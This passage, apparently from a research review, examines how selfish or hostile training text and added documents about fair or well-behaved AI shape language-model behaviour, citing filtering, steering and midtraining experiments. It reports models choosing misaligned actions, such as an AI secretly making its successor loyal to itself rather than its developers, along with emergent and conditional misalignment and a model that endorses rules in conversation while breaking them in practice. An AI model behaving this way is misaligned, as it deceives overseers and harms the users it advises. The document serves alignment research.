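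Real threads also contain disagreement. One reply to the landlord's tip may point out that hiding the fault is illegal, and another may come from a tenant who spent a winter without heating. Kaplan mixed good and bad answers across the training set but included only one answer per question, so the experiment can't show whether a rebuttal on the same page cancels the tip's effect. It does suggest that a few selfish replies among many fair ones would have a small effect on the model's ordinary answers.

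Training that has a small effect on ordinary answers could still have a larger effect in other situations. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples. One of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, was trained on bad security advice diluted with good data and appeared well behaved in standard tests. When the researchers framed their questions as coming from a beginner, it misbehaved more often the more bad advice it had been trained on. A model trained on mixed forum text could similarly learn the contexts where selfish advice is normal. It might answer fairly in a standard test but tell a user whose message reads like a post on a car dealers' forum not to mention a car's rust to buyers.

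## Which text to leave out, keep or add

Developers who find selfish advice in a corpus can remove it, keep it and correct the model later, or add text that shows people dealing fairly with one another. No published experiment appears to have compared how these options affect a model's selfishness. The closest evidence comes from work on abusive language, compassion for animals, and text about AI systems.

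### Removing bad examples and adding good ones

For *Alignment Pretraining*, researchers pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on corpora that differed only in their text about AI. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One corpus was unfiltered. From another, the researchers removed documents that contained terms such as "HAL 9000" or "large language models", or that mentioned a machine alongside a word such as "manipulates". They replaced the removed text, 9.3 percent of the pretraining data, by repeating text that remained. They also added machine-written documents to some corpora, about 1 percent of the total, in which an AI behaved either well or badly in high-stakes situations.

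The researchers then described situations to the models and offered two actions, one of them misaligned. In one situation, an AI designing its successor could secretly make the successor loyal to the AI instead of to the developers. The added documents covered 2,671 of these situations but not the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. For the last column, the researchers told the post-trained models in the prompt that they were helpful, honest and harmless.

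| Training text | Base model, covered situations | Base model, other situations | After post-training, covered situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Unfiltered, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Filtered, plus AI behaving well | 4% | 4% | 7% |
| Unfiltered, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% | 21% |

Removing text about AI helped, but adding examples of AI behaving well helped much more, and filtering made little difference once those examples were added. One likely reason is that many of the added documents showed an AI considering a bad action and explaining why it rejected it, while the filtered corpus had hardly any examples of an AI facing such a choice. Adding the documents lowered the post-trained models' average score on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

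The researchers also tried adding fiction during midtraining, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and loyal AI companion. The fiction was far less effective than documents about the specific decisions in the test. A developer who wants a model to give landlords fair advice would therefore probably gain more from documents about landlords and faulty boilers than from stories about sharing.

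The improvement lasted through further training on harmless material. After another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, the models chose the misaligned action about as often as before. But the added documents did not protect the models against harmful fine-tuning. Emergent misalignment appeared in all of them when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice. One model, trained on the good examples and then on risky financial advice, recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

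These results come from one training run per corpus, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences. The experiment also tested only how an AI treats its developers and users. No model divided money or advised one person on how to treat another. Text about AI may have an unusually strong effect because the prompts told the models they were AI systems, whereas a landlord's forum post describes somebody else. Kumar and colleagues showed that text about people can also change how a model behaves, but nobody knows whether examples of fair landlords would have an effect close in size to the fall from 45 to 9 percent.

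### What a filter takes with it

Filtering loses more useful text if it discards whole pages. A forum thread with one tip about hiding a faulty boiler may also contain a rebuttal and ten posts about how boilers work. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared removing whole documents with removing only the unwanted tokens. It used medical knowledge as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters.

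They tried two ways of filtering tokens. In the first, the model still reads the unwanted words as context but isn't trained to predict them. In the second, it isn't trained to predict them either, and a blank marker replaces them in the text it reads. Applied to the boiler thread, the first method would let a model learn to write the rebuttal without learning to write the tip.

Replacing tokens left the largest model able to predict medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only a thirtyfold cut in computing power. The models trained with replaced tokens scored close to chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

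Medical passages are easier to recognise than selfish ones, however, and the aim was to make the models ignorant of medicine, whereas a developer who filters out selfish advice still wants the model to know about fraud. Rathi and Radford also distinguish knowledge from traits. Their filtered models were easier to train to refuse medical questions, but earlier studies had found that filtering out toxic text makes it harder to train a model to handle toxic requests well.

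Larger models may need filters less, at least for learning to predict text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared unfiltered web text with versions passed through common quality filters, some of which kept as little as 13 percent of the text. As the models grew, those trained on unfiltered text overtook those trained on filtered text, and did so earlier in training. This result is a good reason not to discard forums just because the writing is poor. But a model that predicts text better may also be better at predicting what selfish people write, so the result doesn't show that unfiltered text is harmless to the model's behaviour.

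Developers could also rewrite offensive passages instead of deleting them. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) tested this on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The rewritten text made the smaller models somewhat less toxic but had little effect on the larger ones. Selfish advice would be harder to rewrite, because removing the dishonesty from "Never mention the boiler before they sign" reverses its meaning.

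### Keeping hostile text and correcting the model later

The best argument for keeping bad text is that a model may need to represent a fault clearly before later training can correct it. The researchers behind *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* tested this with the abusive message board 4chan. They started from an idea about how models store information. A model has room for fewer separate directions in its internal activity than there are features to represent, so some features have to share. The researchers measured the entanglement of feature i as

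Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over every other feature j,

where each v is a direction of length 1. The result is 0 if the feature's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. Suppose the direction for abuse has an entanglement of 0.8 with the direction for informal speech. Pushing the model away from abuse would then also make it much more formal.

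In a very small model trained on invented sequences, rare features were more entangled than common ones, but adding examples of them reduced the entanglement. The researchers expected abuse to be a rare feature in a carefully cleaned corpus, so they pretrained models with about a billion parameters on the same 20 billion tokens of clean web text plus different amounts of 4chan text. As they had predicted, simple classifiers detected toxic text more accurately from the internal activity of the models trained on 4chan text, though only by about one percentage point on average.

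They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering the models' internal activity away from the toxic direction. The table shows how toxic an automatic tool rated the models' replies, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Correction | No 4chan text | 4chan text as 10% of corpus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
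| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferences | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The 4chan text made the uncorrected model more toxic, but after any of the corrections, the model trained on 4chan was less toxic than the clean one. The difference was under two points when the correction was training on example answers. Strong steering harmed the models' general ability to predict text. Weak steering of the 4chan-trained model harmed this ability less than strong steering of the clean model did, and also produced less toxicity. Steering worked best when 4chan supplied 10 percent of the corpus, and the steered models became more toxic again above that share.

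*Alignment Pretraining* reports a similar reversal. The model trained on examples of badly behaved AI was the worst of the base models, choosing the misaligned action 51 percent of the time. After post-training it did so 21 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the unfiltered model. Timing seems to matter, since models given the bad examples only during midtraining or at the very end scored 42 and 43 percent after post-training. Keeping bad text throughout pretraining may therefore help later correction, while adding it just before post-training may make the model's behavior worse.

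Selfishness may not behave like toxicity. A slur is usually recognisable from a few words, but recognising a selfish act depends on knowing who gains, who loses and what each person knows. The case for keeping 4chan text also rests on abuse being rare in clean text, whereas selfishness is common there. Novels, court reports and history books are full of people who cheat their partners, so a model trained without any car dealers' forums would probably still represent selfishness well. Zhang and colleagues found a direction for generosity in an ordinary Llama model, which supports this. If so, extra selfish posts would do the usual harm of bad text without making the model's selfishness easier to correct.

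Correction could also remove too much. A model loses little by never using slurs, but one steered away from all self-interest might give poor advice to someone negotiating a salary. A developer who relies on correction has to apply it every time, because anyone who downloads an uncorrected base model gets the 49.5 and not the 2.6.

### Whether added values last

Text about fair dealing is useful only if its effect survives the training that follows. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, studied this with compassion for animals, which developers' usual training hardly touches. They had a model write roughly 2,500 documents, many of which presented concern for animals as something that helpful AI systems naturally develop. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on these documents and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers.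 They then scored both on 26 questions about subjects such as farming and wildlife.

| Further training on ordinary instructions | Copy trained on documents | Copy trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' large initial advantage had disappeared after 5,000 ordinary examples, far fewer than the roughly two million in Olmo 3's post-training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that the copy trained on documents also saw much more text about compassion, about 5.1 million tokens compared with 0.2 million. That difference, rather than the documents' form, may explain their initial advantage.

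Both copies in the table had learned from text in favour of animals, so the table doesn't show that all the compassion disappeared. The question-and-answer copy even improved during training unrelated to animals, so the test may partly measure skill at answering questions. In a separate experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared animal documents with documents about urban density. The animal documents made the model more compassionate towards people, even though they never mentioned people, and the difference was still statistically significant after ordinary instruction training. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to reduce selfishness, but the test had only 15 questions.

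Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that values lasted longer in *Alignment Pretraining* because its researchers added the documents to base models, before any instruction training. *Alignment Pretraining* also used about 5.5 billion tokens of documents about well-behaved AI, roughly a thousand times as many tokens as the documents about animals contained.

More text is no guarantee, however. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice, and tested them on cases where the two conflicted.

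GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter in 90 percent of these cases after training on 190 million tokens of charter documents. Baines and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the 8,192 examples (2 percent) changed to favour profit over the charter, and the model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. It still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so a developer who only asked the model about its principles would have missed the change.

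The few profit-seeking examples also made the model abandon the charter more often as the crew that the charter required became more expensive. Without those examples, the model kept to the charter even when the cost rose. Researchers testing whether a model has learned fairness should therefore vary how much a fair choice costs.

Baines and colleagues also tested two rules that appeared in the documents but not in the fine-tuning examples. The charter documents raised compliance with these rules from 19 to 53 percent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 percent in a smaller Gemma model. The gains were smaller when the documents only described following the rules, without worked examples. A corpus that praises honesty in general may do little to make a model honest in situations the corpus has no worked examples of.

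Replacing the fine-tuning examples with rewards also weakened the documents' effect. In one Gemma model that answered without reasoning first, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points when the researchers fine-tuned the model on examples, but by 8 points when they used rewards. Rewarding models for their own winnings can make them greedy even without any selfish text in training, so a developer who adds documents about fairness also has to check what the later rewards encourage.

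The added text should show more than kindness, because Kumar and colleagues' prosocial models kept sending money to people with long records of cheating. Documents about fair dealing could show people who cooperate with honest partners, ask for evidence when something looks wrong, and stop dealing with cheats.

### Recognising a selfish post

A filter for selfishness has to separate ordinary self-interest from exploitation, as Kumar and colleagues did in their corpora. This distinction is easy to maintain in articles written for the purpose but much harder to draw in a forum post, as these invented examples show.

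| Post | What a good filter would do | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't tell the dealer what you can afford." | Keep it, because this is normal bargaining | Removing it because it recommends secrecy |
| "Say the boiler's just been serviced. She'll never check." | Remove it, because it recommends a harmful lie | Keeping it because it sounds friendly and mentions no money |
| "He said the boiler had just been serviced. It hadn't." | Keep it, because it warns other tenants | Removing it because it resembles the previous post |
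| "Always betray your ally on the last turn." | Keep it if it concerns a board game | Removing it because of the word "betray" |

Communities devoted to chess, salary negotiation or competitive video games use the language of winning and exploiting weaknesses, but their members may be generous people. Removing these subjects would take out text about competition whether or not its writers are selfish. It would also miss a calm post on a parenting forum about cheating a sibling out of an inheritance.

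Even an accurate classifier would remove many innocent posts if exploitative ones are rare. Suppose 1 percent of a million posts recommend exploitation, and a classifier catches 90 percent of these while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the rest. It removes 9,000 exploitative posts and 49,500 innocent ones, so only about 15 percent of the posts it removes are exploitative. It also misses 1,000 exploitative posts. A stricter threshold for removal would keep more innocent posts but also more exploitative ones.

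Experience with simpler targets suggests that these error rates are not pessimistic. The blocklist in *Alignment Pretraining* was made broad enough to catch all 230 hand-labelled examples of hostile machines and similar beings. As a result, it also caught pages about science, software, ecology and government, and the researchers consider it unsuitable for a commercial model. Kumar and colleagues tried to remove comments on how AI assistants behave from articles their model had written. One article that passed the filter described an assistant as "optimized for a world" of manipulation and coercion. A broader search flagged 382 of the 12,439 remaining articles, though not every match was a real failure.

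Filtering may also remove knowledge that honest people need. A tenant checking a landlord's story needs a model that can recognise the usual tricks, and a car buyer needs one that can explain how sellers hide rust. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* cites an earlier study by Longpre and colleagues, which found that filtering out toxic text made models worse at identifying toxicity and at answering questions in most subjects. Filtering out exploitative advice could similarly make models worse at detecting fraud.

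Developers could reduce this loss by deleting recommendations to cheat while keeping warnings, court reports and consumer guides. That would remove mostly authored text and keep descriptive text, but the antisocial articles that changed Kumar and colleagues' models so much were descriptive. A sensible filter would therefore also remove text that presents exploitation as normal, whether or not its author approves.

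### What one percent means

Kumar and colleagues found that a 1 percent dose changes a model's stated beliefs. That percentage isn't a safety limit for pretraining, as converting the dose into tokens shows, so the finding doesn't by itself show that a filter that misses a little text is dangerous.

The ordinary web text came to 14,108,827 tokens, and the mixtures were almost exactly the same size. Not counting repeats, one percent of that is about 141,000 tokens, or roughly 130 articles of 1,080 tokens each.

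| | Fine-tuning mixture | Olmo 3 pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|
| Total size | 14.1 million tokens | 5.93 trillion tokens |
| One percent | 141,000 tokens | 59.3 billion tokens |
| Articles of 1,080 tokens | 130 | 55 million |

The same percentage of the pretraining mix is therefore about 420,000 times as much text. If a developer instead mixed in the same 130 articles, they would make up one token in 42 million, so neither approach reproduces the experiment.

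The stage of training matters as well as the amount of text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, spreading about 5.5 billion tokens of text about badly behaved AI across all of training raised the base model's misalignment from 45 to 51 percent. Using only 500 million such tokens raised it to 74 percent when they made up half of a final stage of one billion tokens. Kumar and colleagues' articles came even later in training, whereas models go through a great deal of other training after any forum posts in a pretraining corpus.

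If 130 selfish posts slip through a pretraining filter, they are probably harmless, but the same 130 posts in a small fine-tuning set deserve attention. A developer with limited time should check the late stages of training first, because the datasets are smaller and quicker to inspect, and each document probably has more influence.

### What developers do now

Rathi and Radford report that most leading developers use basic data filtering as part of their safety work, and cite documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The filters they discuss target toxicity and dangerous knowledge, not selfish motives. The Allen Institute has published details of how it chose web pages for Olmo 3. The selection method favors text that resembles good explanations, including answers from a Reddit forum, so it could also favor selfish advice that is explained well.

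Olmo 3's published post-training data doesn't clearly fill the gap. According to *Alignment Pretraining*, the safety examples in that data deal largely with toxic language and with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information. They might teach a model to refuse to write a threat but teach it little about whether to help a landlord mislead a tenant.

Other companies may do more than they disclose. Baines and colleagues based their methods on public information and warn that leading developers may work differently. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the choice of pretraining text helps make a commercial model behave fairly.

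### Testing a proposed filter

A developer who wants to remove posts that recommend gaining from another person by deceit or pressure should, before training anything, have several people independently label a few thousand posts, including many hard cases from bargaining, gaming and consumer forums. If the labellers can't agree, a classifier trained on their labels won't be reliable. The developer should also report the classifier's errors separately for each subject, because a low average error rate could hide the removal of nearly everything about salary negotiation.

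The developer can next test cheaply whether the posts matter at all by pretraining small models on corpora in which exploitative advice makes up 0, 5 or 10 percent of the text. An ordinary crawl would contain far less than 5 percent. Each of the small models in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* took up to 12 hours on 16 graphics processors, which would cost about $340 at the $1.75 per processor-hour assumed in *Alignment Pretraining*. Such models are too weak to follow a complicated game, but researchers can measure how much probability they assign to honest and dishonest replies. If even a 10 percent share makes no difference, filtering out a much smaller natural share is hard to justify, unless there is reason to expect larger models to react differently.

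If the posts do matter, the main experiment needs models that can play games and give advice, and several corpora:

| Corpus | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | How the model behaves without any change |
| Exploitative advice removed | The effect of the proposed filter |
| Same amount removed at random from the same forums | Whether losing any forum text has the same effect |
| All threads on bargaining and sales removed | Whether a simple topic filter does as well, and what knowledge it costs |
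| Unfiltered, plus documents about fair dealing | Whether adding text works better than removing it |
| Unfiltered, plus neutral documents on the same conflicts | Whether the fairness of the added text matters |

The developer has to pretrain new models to test removal, because a post's influence is hard to remove from a trained model. Pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model like those in *Alignment Pretraining* costs about $35,000, so three runs on each of the first four corpora would cost about $420,000. The last two corpora would cost much less to test, because the developer can add the documents to the finished unfiltered base models in a final training stage. A stage of one billion tokens is less than 0.2 percent of the 550 billion tokens used before it.

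Every model should then go through the same post-training and be tested before and after it. The tests should include dictator and trust games, worded in many ways and varying how much the model gives up by being fair, as well as requests from landlords and sellers for advice. Other questions should check whether the model can spot a fraud, negotiate a fair salary for a user and stop cooperating with a cheat.

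To find out whether any benefit lasts, the developer should fine-tune separate copies of each model on tens of thousands of ordinary instructions, on examples of which 2 percent favour profit over fairness, and on harmful advice. It should train another copy by rewarding it for its own winnings. The evidence so far suggests that a filter would fail the harmful-advice test, but a developer who plans to let customers fine-tune the model needs to know how badly it would fail.

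The developer should decide in advance what result would justify the filter. A reasonable rule would require the filtered models to act more fairly after post-training than models trained with random forum posts removed, and by more than the usual difference between runs. The filtered models should also not become noticeably worse at spotting fraud. If adding documents about fair dealing achieves the same improvement, the developer should do that and keep the forums.
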